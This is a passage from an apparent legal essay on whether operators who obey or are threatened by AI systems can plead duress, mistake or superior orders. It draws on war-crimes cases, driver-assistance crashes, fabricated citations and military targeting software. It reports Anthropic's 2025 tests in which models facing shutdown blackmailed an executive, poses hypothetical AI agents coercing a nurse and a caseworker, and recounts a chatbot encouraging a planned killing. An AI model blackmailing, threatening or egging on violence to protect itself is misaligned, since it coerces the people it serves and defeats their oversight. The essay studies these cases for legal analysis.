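Killing normally fails the test of proportion, because a judge can't rank one innocent life above another. But Cassese thought Erdemović's case might be different. If Erdemović had refused, the other soldiers would probably have shot the same men and then him. Cassese cited the case of Masetti, who had commanded a firing squad during the Second World War. An Italian court acquitted him, partly because his refusal would not have saved the prisoners. Cassese also imagined a van driver who learns on arrival that his passengers are about to be executed. The killers order him to shoot one of the passengers or die. In Cassese's view, the law can't demand martyrdom. A light sentence doesn't solve the problem either, because any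 conviction means that the accused should have acted differently.

Cassese has the better argument about blame. Excusing the soldiers would not excuse the leader who threatened them, which weakens the majority's worry about impunity. The prospect of prison is also unlikely to influence a soldier who expects to die within minutes. But Cassese's exception would be hard to apply, because every member of a firing squad can say that the others would have fired anyway, even though some of the victims might have lived if enough of the squad had refused.

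The Appeals Chamber also found that Erdemović had not understood the difference between the charges when he pleaded guilty. In January 1998 he pleaded guilty to a war crime instead, which the majority considered less serious. Both sides recommended seven years, and in March the judges gave him five. They accepted that he had faced a real risk of death and "had to kill or be killed". They also gave him credit for his confession, remorse and help to the prosecution, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reduction was due to duress.

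Four months later, states adopted the Rome Statute, which did not follow the majority. Article 31(1)(d) allows duress as a defence to any crime, including killing, if the accused acted "necessarily and reasonably" to avoid the threat and did not intend to cause a greater harm than the one avoided.

Cassese considered whether refusing would be futile only when the accused had faced a threat to life or limb. Without such a threat, his argument gives an operator no defence, even if the AI system would have gone ahead without them, as it often will. The caseworker therefore can't rely on it just by saying that her approval on Thursday made no difference because the system would have stopped payments automatically on Friday.

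### Why duress failed in Ongwen

The best-known test of Article 31(1)(d) is the case of Dominic Ongwen. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in Uganda, abducted him as a child, and he rose to command one of its brigades. At his trial before the ICC he argued that the group's leader, Joseph Kony, had kept him under a continuing threat of death.

The International Criminal Court's judges rejected Dominic Ongwen's duress defence in 2021. The American Society of International Law's summary, *Ongwen at the International Criminal Court*, reports that they did not find him completely subordinate to Kony, and that they noted his high rank and that he could have left. The Appeals Chamber unanimously upheld his conviction the following year. The Conversation's *Dominic Ongwen* criticises the trial judges for looking at only one element of duress, the existence of a threat, and suggests that the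 Statute should allow partial defences. The Statute currently has no intermediate verdict for someone who was both a victim of an armed group and one of its commanders. The judges did take his abduction into account in sentencing him to 25 years instead of life.

The Ongwen ruling suggests that an operator can't rely on a general atmosphere of fear. A court will ask what would have happened to the operator for refusing, and whether they could have escaped.

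### Whether the threat must come from a person

A person can act under duress without an explicit threat. *The King v Anna Rowan* (2024), decided by the High Court of Australia, concerned a woman with a mild intellectual disability whom a jury had convicted of taking part in her partner's sexual abuse of their daughters. The partner had been violent towards the family for years. The trial judge had not let the jury consider duress because he saw no evidence of a threat that had forced her to commit the offences. All five High Court judges held that the jury should have considered it, because the partner's past violence could turn a demand, even an unspoken one, into a threat of what he would do if she refused.

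The prosecution had argued that the lower court was really applying an English doctrine called duress of circumstances. The doctrine developed in the 1980s, partly from a case about a man who drove on a pavement to escape a violent gang. It excuses people who reasonably break the law to avoid death or serious injury, even if nobody told them to break it. Four of the High Court judges found that the lower court had not used the doctrine, so they did not decide whether Australia should adopt it. *Duress*, a guide for trial judges from the Judicial Commission of New South Wales, goes further, stating that *Rowan* confirmed the doctrine is not part of Australian common law.

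The fifth judge, James Edelman, saw "no principled basis" for distinguishing between sources of extreme pressure. But he accepted that the Australian common law of duress has so far covered only threats by humans. A person under any other kind of pressure has to plead necessity, which he called a "shadowy, uncertain defence".

Suppose an AI agent controls a hospital's ventilators. Without instruction from any human, it tells a nurse that it will switch off a patient's ventilator unless she sends it confidential records. She believes the threat, has no time to get help, and sends the records.

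In England, she could rely on duress of circumstances if ordinary duress did not apply. If she were charged with an international crime, the source of the threat wouldn't matter, because under the Rome Statute it may come from other persons or from "other circumstances beyond that person's control". The *Model Penal Code* is less clear because it refers to "unlawful force", and software can't commit a crime. But the Code separately justifies conduct that avoids a greater harm than it causes, and saving the patient matters more than keeping the records secret.

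The nurse could have difficulty under Australian common law. If duress requires a human threat, an AI agent's threat would not qualify, even though the same words from a human hacker would. She would then have to rely on necessity, and might lose if the judge took a narrow view of that defence. The Commonwealth Code is more favourable to her. It requires a belief that "a threat has been made" but doesn't specify by whom, and it has a separate defence for sudden or extraordinary emergencies.

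Edelman also disagreed with the other judges about whether the threatener must demand the crime. He gave the example of two prisoners who escape to save their lives. The first was told to join the escape or die. The second was told to kill a fellow prisoner or die, and ran away instead. If the threatener must demand the crime charged, only the first prisoner has a defence, though the second behaved at least as well. The same problem could arise if an AI agent threatened someone without specifying a crime. Edelman would ask whether the person had any reasonable alternative, and would treat a demand only as evidence that they did not.

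### Three threats to the caseworker and a false alarm

Suppose a relative who wants to ruin the disabled man uses an AI agent to send the caseworker messages warning that someone will hurt her daughter unless she stops the payments. This is an ordinary human threat, and the software is no more important than a telephone would be. The threat needn't be explicit. In *Lynch*, a case from Northern Ireland in the 1970s, a man drove a known IRA gunman and his companions to a murder. Nobody had threatened him directly, but he knew that people who disobeyed the gunman risked being shot, and the court accepted that a jury could find an implied threat.

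The caseworker would have difficulty claiming duress if the messages gave her until Friday, because an English court would expect her to report them to the police. She would have a better case if the relative was already outside her daughter's school and the agent was monitoring her phone.

Suppose an AI agent in the benefits office discovers that the caseworker is having an affair and threatens to reveal it unless she approves the stop. In experiments that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers managed email at a fictional company. They learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and many tried to blackmail him. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the results show that models can make such threats but don't measure how often they would in an ordinary office.

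In England the caseworker has no defence, because exposure is neither death nor serious injury. The same would be true if her manager, rather than software, had made the threat. Under the Australian Code, exposure can count as a threatened harm. But she could probably ask her employer to disconnect the agent before it sent anything, and a jury is unlikely to think it reasonable to leave a disabled man without income for three months to keep her secret. The jury might be more sympathetic if the agent had only demanded that she backdate a form.

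The caseworker may also lose her job if overriding the system too often lowers her performance score. Insurers' staff and delivery riders work under algorithmic targets too. Dismissal is the most realistic of the threats, and the one the law of duress is least likely to recognise.

In the last case, nobody makes a threat. A monitoring system at a reservoir reports that the dam is about to burst and drown a village downstream. It also reports that the only way to prevent this is to open a gate and flood a farm. The operator opens the gate, but the dam is sound.

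English law can excuse a mistaken operator if her belief was reasonable. Whether it was reasonable depends on the system's record, what other instruments showed and how much time she had. She needn't have been certain, so she could have had good cause to fear for the village even if half of such alarms had been false. But if she could see on a camera that the water was low and ignored this, her belief was probably unreasonable. She would also have to explain why she didn't evacuate the village instead.

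Under the New South Wales guide for judges, the belief in danger of a defendant who claims duress must be genuine but can be mistaken. This would help an operator who trusted the system too much, though the jury would still consider what a reasonable person in her position would have done. But the guide covers threats made by people, so a false alarm from the system would not count. The operator would have to rely on necessity instead, or on the emergency defence if the charge was federal.

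### Why losing a job is normally not duress

According to the Irish commission, the main reason to limit duress to threats of death or serious harm is that a person who gives in to a threat injures someone innocent, so society can expect people to resist less severe threats. The caseworker in the benefits office does this kind of injury when she protects her own income by taking away someone else's.

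Even if a threat to her income could count as duress, she would have other difficulties. A score that rewards speed is not an order to stop this man's payments unlawfully, just as the loan shark's threats in *Cole* were not an order to rob a building society. She could also complain, refuse and challenge any dismissal, or find another job. These options may leave her worse off, but they are usually safer than refusing a gunman.

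The majority's argument in Erdemović is more persuasive when the threat is dismissal than it was in that case. If fear of dismissal excused unlawful decisions, an employer could protect its entire workforce from prosecution by threatening to sack anyone who disobeyed the AI system, a threat that is easy to make and often lawful.

Some lawmakers and courts have nevertheless considered a wider rule. In 1980, a law reform body in the Australian state of Victoria proposed that, except in cases of murder and serious injury, duress should include threats to property, livelihood and reputation if the person could not fairly be expected to accept the risk. Kentucky's highest court once allowed a defendant charged with a regulatory offence to rely on fear of great injury to "person, reputation, or property". The Australian Commonwealth Code goes furthest, because it allows a threat of dismissal to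 count as duress for any federal offence. A jury might excuse a single parent who signed an inaccurate attendance record to keep her job, but it probably would not excuse her for knowingly leaving a disabled man without money.

There is a stronger case for considering the pressure at sentencing. A caseworker who stops payments because she fears losing her home is less blameworthy than one who does it for a bonus. A judge could consider how likely her dismissal was, how much it would have harmed her, and whether she had protested. Cassese's objection to mitigation has little force here, because the caseworker should have acted differently. The law can reasonably require someone to give up a job, though not their life, to prevent a serious wrong.

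The same pressure can count against the employer. If managers knew that staff could meet the target only by ignoring claimants' letters, they may have encouraged the offence. English courts can convict someone who helped or encouraged a crime even when duress excuses the person who carried it out. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the managers knew. Where they can't, a regulator or civil court could ask the easier question of whether the target was reasonable. A court could reduce her sentence without increasing the managers', but punishing her alone would leave the source of the pressure in place.

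### People who expose themselves to threats

People generally can't plead duress if they have put themselves in the threatener's power. In England, this applies to those who associate with criminals when they foresee, or should foresee, a risk of violent threats. Cassese applied a similar rule to soldiers. He wanted a trial court to determine whether Erdemović had knowingly joined or stayed in a unit intent on war crimes. Erdemović said he had chosen the unit because it sabotaged artillery and had no reputation for brutality at the time.

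The caseworker did nothing comparable by taking a job in a benefits office, even if she knew it used a strict scoring system. The rule is more likely to affect people who work for AI agents. Suppose a man accepts a job delivering parcels, and after the third delivery the agent warns that "associates" will break his legs if he stops. If the deliveries seemed innocent, he didn't knowingly associate with criminals. If the agent had hired him to use stolen passwords, an English court would probably say he should have expected threats from whoever was behind the agent.

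Under the Australian Code, he would lose the defence only if he had joined the threatener to do the kind of thing he was later charged with. If he had joined to use stolen passwords, he might still be able to plead duress to a later charge of smuggling drugs. The exclusion also refers to a threat made by or on behalf of "a person". If the agent was acting on its own, a literal reading would let him keep the defence even though he had willingly committed crimes for it. Courts could avoid this result by holding that his response was not reasonable, but it would be simpler for the legislature to amend the exclusion.

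## Court decisions on people who relied on software

People who blame software in court usually say that they trusted it, and rarely that it ordered or threatened them. Under the rules on mistake, this trust should defeat a charge that requires knowledge but not one that requires only carelessness. Most of the decided cases fit this prediction, though few involve anyone who risked a penalty for ignoring the software.

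### Drivers who trusted the system

In March 2009 an English driver, Robert Jones, followed his satnav along a steep, narrow path near Todmorden in West Yorkshire until his BMW hit a fence at the edge of a cliff. He said he trusted the device because it kept showing the path as a road. Magistrates convicted him of careless driving. Drivers commit that offence if they fall below the standard of a competent and careful driver, whatever they honestly believe. Jones could also see the path getting narrower, which was better evidence than the satnav's map.

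In March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver in an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds earlier but did not identify her as a pedestrian in the car's path. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving tests, and Vasquez looked up too late to prevent the crash. Police said she had been streaming a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages.

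The software gave Vasquez no instruction. It kept driving unless she intervened, so her wrong was an omission, like that of a caseworker who lets an automatic stop go through. In 2019 prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for charging Uber, and in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. The US National Transportation Safety Board had named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but it also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. Because of the plea, no jury decided how closely a person can reasonably be expected to monitor a car that nearly always drives itself.

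### Dividing the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury considered something close to that question in 2025. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Autopilot, despite its name, is a driver-assistance system that needs constant oversight. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

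McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected it to brake for an obstacle. He had already settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, so Tesla was the only defendant at trial. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, and it had strong evidence, since he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, accepted that McGee had been negligent. But he said Tesla had let drivers behave recklessly because Autopilot did not switch off as soon as they showed signs of distraction. He also objected that Tesla allowed people to use the system on roads it was not designed for.

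The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible. CBT News, which covers the car trade, reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for the Benavides estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Those sums imply total losses of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla alone has to pay, so Tesla owes about $243 million in total. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) quotes the jury instruction on gross negligence, which required conduct so careless that it amounted to "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives, safety or rights.

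Under this approach, a user's trust in a system can count against its maker without clearing the user. Nobody had to choose between blaming the driver and blaming Tesla, as a criminal court would have to if it tried either of them. The approach also made how Tesla had designed the driver's role part of the case, because Schreiber complained that Tesla relied on drivers to pay attention and did too little to make sure they did.

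The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, so the verdict may not last. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, summarised on its web page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber objects to the size of the punitive award and to what it sees as a new duty on carmakers to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court accepts the second objection, a carmaker could defend itself by showing that its safeguards were no worse than its competitors', even if they did little to keep drivers attentive.

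### A false match in Detroit

Police officers who use face recognition cannot confirm the name it gives them just by looking up, as a driver can check the road. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Software had matched a blurry image from the shop's security video to an old driving licence photograph of him. The printed match report carried a warning that it was only a lead and did not give officers probable cause, the level of evidence American police need for an arrest.

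To strengthen the case, a detective put Williams's photograph in a line-up. The person who picked it out worked for the shop's security contractor and had seen only the video of the theft. This check was nearly worthless because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in that video. Williams said that when he held the image from the video next to his face, one detective conceded that the computer must have got it wrong. Police released him after about 30 hours in custody.

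Williams sued. American police officers are immune from such claims unless they violated a clearly established right, so an officer who could show that it was reasonable to rely on the match and the line-up might have escaped liability. The city settled in 2024, before a trial could decide the point. It paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based only on a face-recognition match, or on a line-up that simply follows from one.

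### People who asked a chatbot to help them do wrong

Jones and McGee said that software had misled them about the facts, whereas Jaswant Singh Chail knew that his plan to kill the Queen was a crime. On Christmas Day 2021, royal protection officers caught him with a loaded crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where she was staying. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. Sarai called his plan "very wise". Krook adds that when Chail told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and when he doubted that he could get into the castle, it assured him that he could.

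According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Star Wars fan encouraged to kill late Queen by AI chatbot jailed*, Chail entered guilty pleas to three charges: one under the Treason Act, one of threatening to kill, and one of possessing the crossbow in public. The chatbot's encouragement was therefore relevant only to his sentence. In his sentencing remarks in *R v Chail*, Hilliard (2023) said the main difficulty was conflicting psychiatric evidence about Chail's state of mind. Durbin, Mackintosh and White (2023) reported for the BBC that Hilliard concluded Chail had acted on homicidal thoughts that began before he became psychotic, and so deserved prison. He sentenced Chail to nine years, with Chail to stay in a secure hospital until he was well enough to serve the rest in prison.

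Krook argues that a human in Sarai's place would probably have been guilty as an accessory. He cites a 1997 appeal in which the judges thought that saying "oh goody" on hearing that someone planned to kill his wife would be enough to make a husband an accessory. But Chail would have been just as guilty if his accessory had been human.

In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game Subnautica, and promised up to $250 million more if the studio did well enough. Krafton's chief executive came to fear that he had agreed to a "pushover" contract, and he used ChatGPT to plan the removal of the studio's chief executive, Ted Gill. Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery found that Krafton's chief executive "consulted an artificial intelligence chatbot to contrive a corporate 'takeover' strategy", as Fortune (2026) reports.

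In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, decided on 16 March 2026, Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery held that Krafton had broken the purchase agreement. She ordered the company to reinstate Gill and extended the period for earning the bonus by the length of his absence, according to Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*. Pleading reliance would not have helped Krafton, because a company that breaks a contract is normally liable whether or not it had good advice.

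An executive who consults a lawyer can normally keep the conversation confidential, and can sometimes cite the advice later as a sign of good faith. The law firm Sidley warns that executives' chats with AI tools may not be confidential unless they involve legal advice from a lawyer, so the other side in a court case may be able to obtain them. In the Krafton and Chail cases, the plaintiffs or prosecutors used chat logs as evidence of the user's plans.

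### Lawyers and invented citations

Most court decisions about reliance on AI concern lawyers and litigants who cited cases that do not exist. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two sets of lawyers, the English High Court held that a lawyer who uses AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research, as it does to one who relies on a trainee's work.

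One of the two cases was an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, and many of the rest were to cases that did not contain the quoted words or support the argument. The client, Hamad Al-Haroun, had found the citations using AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, copied them into his own witness statement without checking them. The judges thought it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research.

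The judges could have treated Hussain's use of fake citations as contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. But contempt requires that the person knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, and negligence isn't enough. The judges were satisfied that Hussain had not realised the citations were fake. One of the invented decisions bore the name of the judge who was to read the papers, so a deliberate deception could not have worked. His trust in the research therefore protected him from contempt proceedings, but the judges still referred him to the solicitors' regulator.

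In the other case, Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a man seeking emergency housing. One of them carried the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. When the council's solicitor said he could not find the cases, Forey drafted a reply that treated the problem as "cosmetic errors", and the man's solicitors sent it. A judge ordered Forey and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

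Forey denied using AI for her research. She later said she might have read AI summaries in internet search results without realising what they were, but she had no evidence that the fake cases came from there. The High Court reasoned that either she had invented the citations deliberately or she had used AI and her denial was untrue, and that both would be contempt. If she had admitted early on that she had honestly trusted an AI tool, she might have been in Hussain's position, guilty of serious carelessness but not of contempt. The judges nevertheless referred her to her regulator instead of starting contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because the people who trained and supervised her might also have been at fault.

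The judges completely cleared one person in the Haringey case, Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal at the law centre who had sent the reply about the citations under her own name. Her emails and notes showed that she had asked Forey for the cases several times, reported everything to her supervising solicitor, and sent only the text he approved. The judges found her "not at fault in any way". They referred her supervisor to his regulator because the council's letter had warned him clearly and he had done too little about it.

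Of these cases, the paralegal's comes closest to a successful plea of following instructions, but her instructions came from humans rather than software. She was unqualified, had no duty to verify the law, and raised the problem with people who had that duty. A caseworker could make some of the same points if she reported that her system could not read scanned letters and her manager told her to carry on. But her position would be weaker than the paralegal's if her job included reading the letters.

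### A prosecutor's non-existent case

Officials can make the same mistake when deciding what to do to someone. In April 2026 Ravinder Dhillon, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), decided to continue prosecuting a boy for a rape he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written reasons referred three times to a 2024 decision, *R v J*, that does not exist. Her superior confirmed the prosecution six days later, and the citation remained in the record until the boy's lawyers saw it in October. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) gives this chronology from the judgment, *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*.

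Dhillon said she had meant a 2009 decision of the House of Lords. The boy's lawyers replied that her legal propositions did not appear in that case either. According to Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but gave a "firm answer" that it made no difference, because the principles she had applied were not wrong in law. The judges did not say how the citation arose or announce any sanction. The Guardian reported that it came from an AI summary in an internet search, and the CPS told the newspaper that the error came from legal research on the internet.

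The judges could correct Dhillon's reasoning because they knew the law and could check each principle without the fake case. A mistake of fact like the caseworker's is harder to correct, because someone can know the law and still not know what the man's letter said.

The Court of Appeal also left the outcome unchanged in an assault case in which a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would bring the highest sentence and make a judge weep. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), summarising another Guardian article, reports that the court condemned the practice but refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence. The officer lost their frontline role. An official can thus face consequences for misusing AI without the offender benefiting.

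### How many cases there are, and what the penalties depend on

By late November 2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had recorded 2,334 cases worldwide that involved invented legal material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools and doubts that the problem was ever very large. The fall may also partly reflect a shift from invented cases to real cases cited for points they do not support, which are harder to notice.

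The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had 100 entries by 28 October, though Lee stresses that some are only suspected or disputed. People representing themselves account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which searched published judgments for a wider range of problems with AI tools, found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026.

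Penalties for lawyers are mostly modest. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed Charlotin's American entries in October. Of the 587 that involved lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though these figures include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. A Canadian tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such figure in the country (Law Times, *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

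Courts treat trust in the software as an ordinary professional failing and punish attempts to hide it more severely. They usually reduce the penalty for candour, not because a machine produced the error. In February 2026 one American appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In June another suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and said that an early admission and apology might have reduced the penalty. In 2023 a Colorado lawyer was suspended for a year and a day, most of it conditional, after he noticed the fake cases before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern.

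### When reliance has worked

Abid Hussain avoided contempt proceedings because contempt requires more than carelessness. In *Olsen*, another English case from 2025, the standard of proof helped two people who were representing themselves. They had relied on a summary of a nonexistent case, which they said came from their "legal network". The judge decided, somewhat reluctantly, not to summon them for contempt, because he doubted that any court could be sure they knew the case was fake.

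Someone who relies on software with no duty to check it can win compensation when it is wrong. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay, saying that another page of its website gave the correct rule. It also argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay him. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

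Moffatt had done nothing wrong, so he needed no excuse, but his case helps to explain the others. He could rely on the company that ran the website to keep it accurate. Jones had to watch the road and Abid Hussain had to verify his citations, and courts would not let either of them hand that job over to software. The caseworker has a duty to consider the disabled man's reason, so her position is closer to Abid Hussain's than to Moffatt's, unless her employer has given the job of reading letters to someone else.

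The manufacturer shared fault only in Benavides, where a civil jury could divide blame by percentage. A criminal court may give a convicted operator a lighter sentence because the system was badly designed, but it can't impose part of that sentence on the manufacturer. If prosecutors bring no separate case against the manufacturer, as in Tempe, only the operator bears criminal responsibility.

### Cases that never reach a judgment

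These decisions probably make reliance on software look less successful as an excuse than it is. A prosecutor who believes that an operator reasonably trusted a system may not bring charges. Suppose that 100 operators follow bad AI instructions and 60 of them have a good excuse. Prosecutors recognise 55 of those excuses and charge the other 45 operators, and the courts acquit the five who had a good excuse. The excuse would then succeed in 11% of the court cases, although it protected 60% of the operators. Nobody knows the real figures, because prosecutors seldom publish their reasons for not charging someone.

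Settlements and guilty pleas leave fewer cases for courts to decide. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, McGee settled before the Tesla trial, and Detroit settled with Williams. Vasquez and Chail pleaded guilty. Each of them had reasons to avoid a trial, such as cost, publicity or the risk of a heavier sentence, that were unrelated to the strength of the argument about software.

The cases that reach judgment also over-represent errors that are easy to detect. An opposing lawyer can find a fake citation in minutes by searching for it, and has good reason to tell the judge. A disabled man whose payments stop may never learn that software recommended it, let alone that the official who approved the recommendation did not open his letter. Lee told the Guardian that even the recorded citation cases may be the "tip of the iceberg", since many lower courts do not publish their decisions.

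Nearly everyone in these cases was also free to ignore the software. No employer penalised Jones for leaving the satnav's route, and nobody threatened to dismiss Hussain for checking a citation. The decisions therefore offer little guidance on how to judge an operator who has two minutes for each file and whose score falls with every override.

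## What investigations of targeting, welfare and insurance systems found

Operators who have only seconds for each decision, or who face consequences for rejecting the system's answer, rarely appear in court. But journalists, researchers and public inquiries have studied several organisations where people work under these conditions. Their evidence varies widely in quality, from anonymous interviews to officials' testimony under oath before a royal commission.

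### What Lavender and the Gospel produce

On 3 April 2024, six months into the war in Gaza, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham about Lavender, a system that the Israeli army was reportedly using to find people to attack. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) summarises the article's main claims. Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from phone data, photographs and social connections. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how well they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, reportedly as many as 37,000 at one point.

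Human Rights Watch (2024) explains how such a score probably comes about. In a presentation in February 2023, an officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described software "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. Its developers start with people the army already suspects. The software looks for features these people share, then searches for those features in the rest of the population. A 2021 book by the head of the unit mentions features such as belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Civilians who flee their homes in a war also change phones and addresses. Officers reportedly set the score at which someone becomes a target.

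The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) lists buildings and other structures. According to media reports that Human Rights Watch cites, these include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army attacks to shock residents into putting pressure on Hamas. An officer who knows that a strike has this purpose can see that it is unlawful without understanding the software. A third tool, Where's Daddy?, tracks mobile phones and alerts operators when a marked person reaches a particular place, often the family home.

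### Twenty seconds for each target

Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces the passage of Abraham's article that matters most for the operator's excuse. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the person was a man. The officers reportedly did this knowing that the system erred in about 10% of cases.

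At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, 3,700 of those names would be wrong, and the check would find few of them. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, explains that officers treated any woman on the list as a mistake because the army knew of no female operatives, so every wrongly marked man would pass. For example, if 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and 20 of those 100 belong to women, removing the women leaves 80 errors among 980 names and lowers the error rate only from 10% to about 8%.

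The 10% figure is uncertain because it depends on what counts as an error. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, quote a source who said the numbers changed with "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". Counting only fighters as operatives produces more errors than also counting people with looser ties to the group. Meyer reports that the training data included some civil defence workers.

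### The army's denial and the anonymous sources

The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who might be one. In a statement that Meyer quotes, it described Lavender as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said it attacks only military targets and does not carry out strikes when it expects excessive harm to civilians. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, army rules also require that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify a target. The army has been more open about the Gospel. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), it has described such a tool on its website and claims that the system helps it find enemy combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

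The two accounts of Lavender are partly compatible. A database that cross-references intelligence sources can also rank the people in it, and officers under pressure can skip an examination that the rules require. The army described its rules, while Abraham's sources gave their own account of what they did. Logs of how long analysts kept each file open could settle whether they skipped the examination, but the army has not published any.

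Abraham relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, and Meyer writes that Fortune could not verify their accounts. The officers risked prosecution by talking, so they are less likely to have made things up, but they may have generalised from their own units. Human Rights Watch independently confirmed that the army uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does. It could not document when or where the army used any of these systems, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. Without that information, outsiders can't count the deaths to which the systems contributed, so Scharf and Bazzy's estimate that roughly 25,000 people died in strikes on AI-identified targets deserves little weight. Wolf notes that the factual basis of the Lavender report is disputed and uses it only to illustrate how armies might use such systems.

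### The analyst's position

If the sources are right, the order came from the analysts' superiors, who approved the use of Lavender's lists and set the threshold. An analyst charged with killing a civilian could base a plea of superior orders on that approval. Under the black flag test that Israeli courts have applied since the Kafr Qasim trial, the plea would depend on how obviously illegal the order was.

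Confirming that a name belonged to a man did not tell an analyst whether the man was a civilian. However, the army reportedly did not forbid analysts from opening the intelligence file. An analyst who had time to look and chose not to has a weaker excuse than one whose commander demanded an approval every 20 seconds.

An officer can more easily tell how many civilians a strike is expected to kill than whether the target has been misidentified. Abraham's sources said the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. Sarah Harrison, a former US Department of Defense lawyer quoted by Scharf and Bazzy, says that 15 civilian deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but that an army can't lawfully set a tolerable number for a whole category of targets. An officer who knew the target was junior and his neighbours were at home had a reason to question the strike,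 even if Lavender had identified the target correctly.

A strike in late 2023 shows the same division between what the software did and what people did. Israeli forces used an experimental tool to analyse the phone calls of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, and find his approximate location. Some in the military warned that to be sure of killing him, they would have to destroy several apartment buildings, but the military approved a strike. It killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Scharf and Bazzy use the case to argue that AI complicates accountability, but it seems a poor example, because the tool's estimate was good enough to find him and people decided how many civilian deaths to accept.

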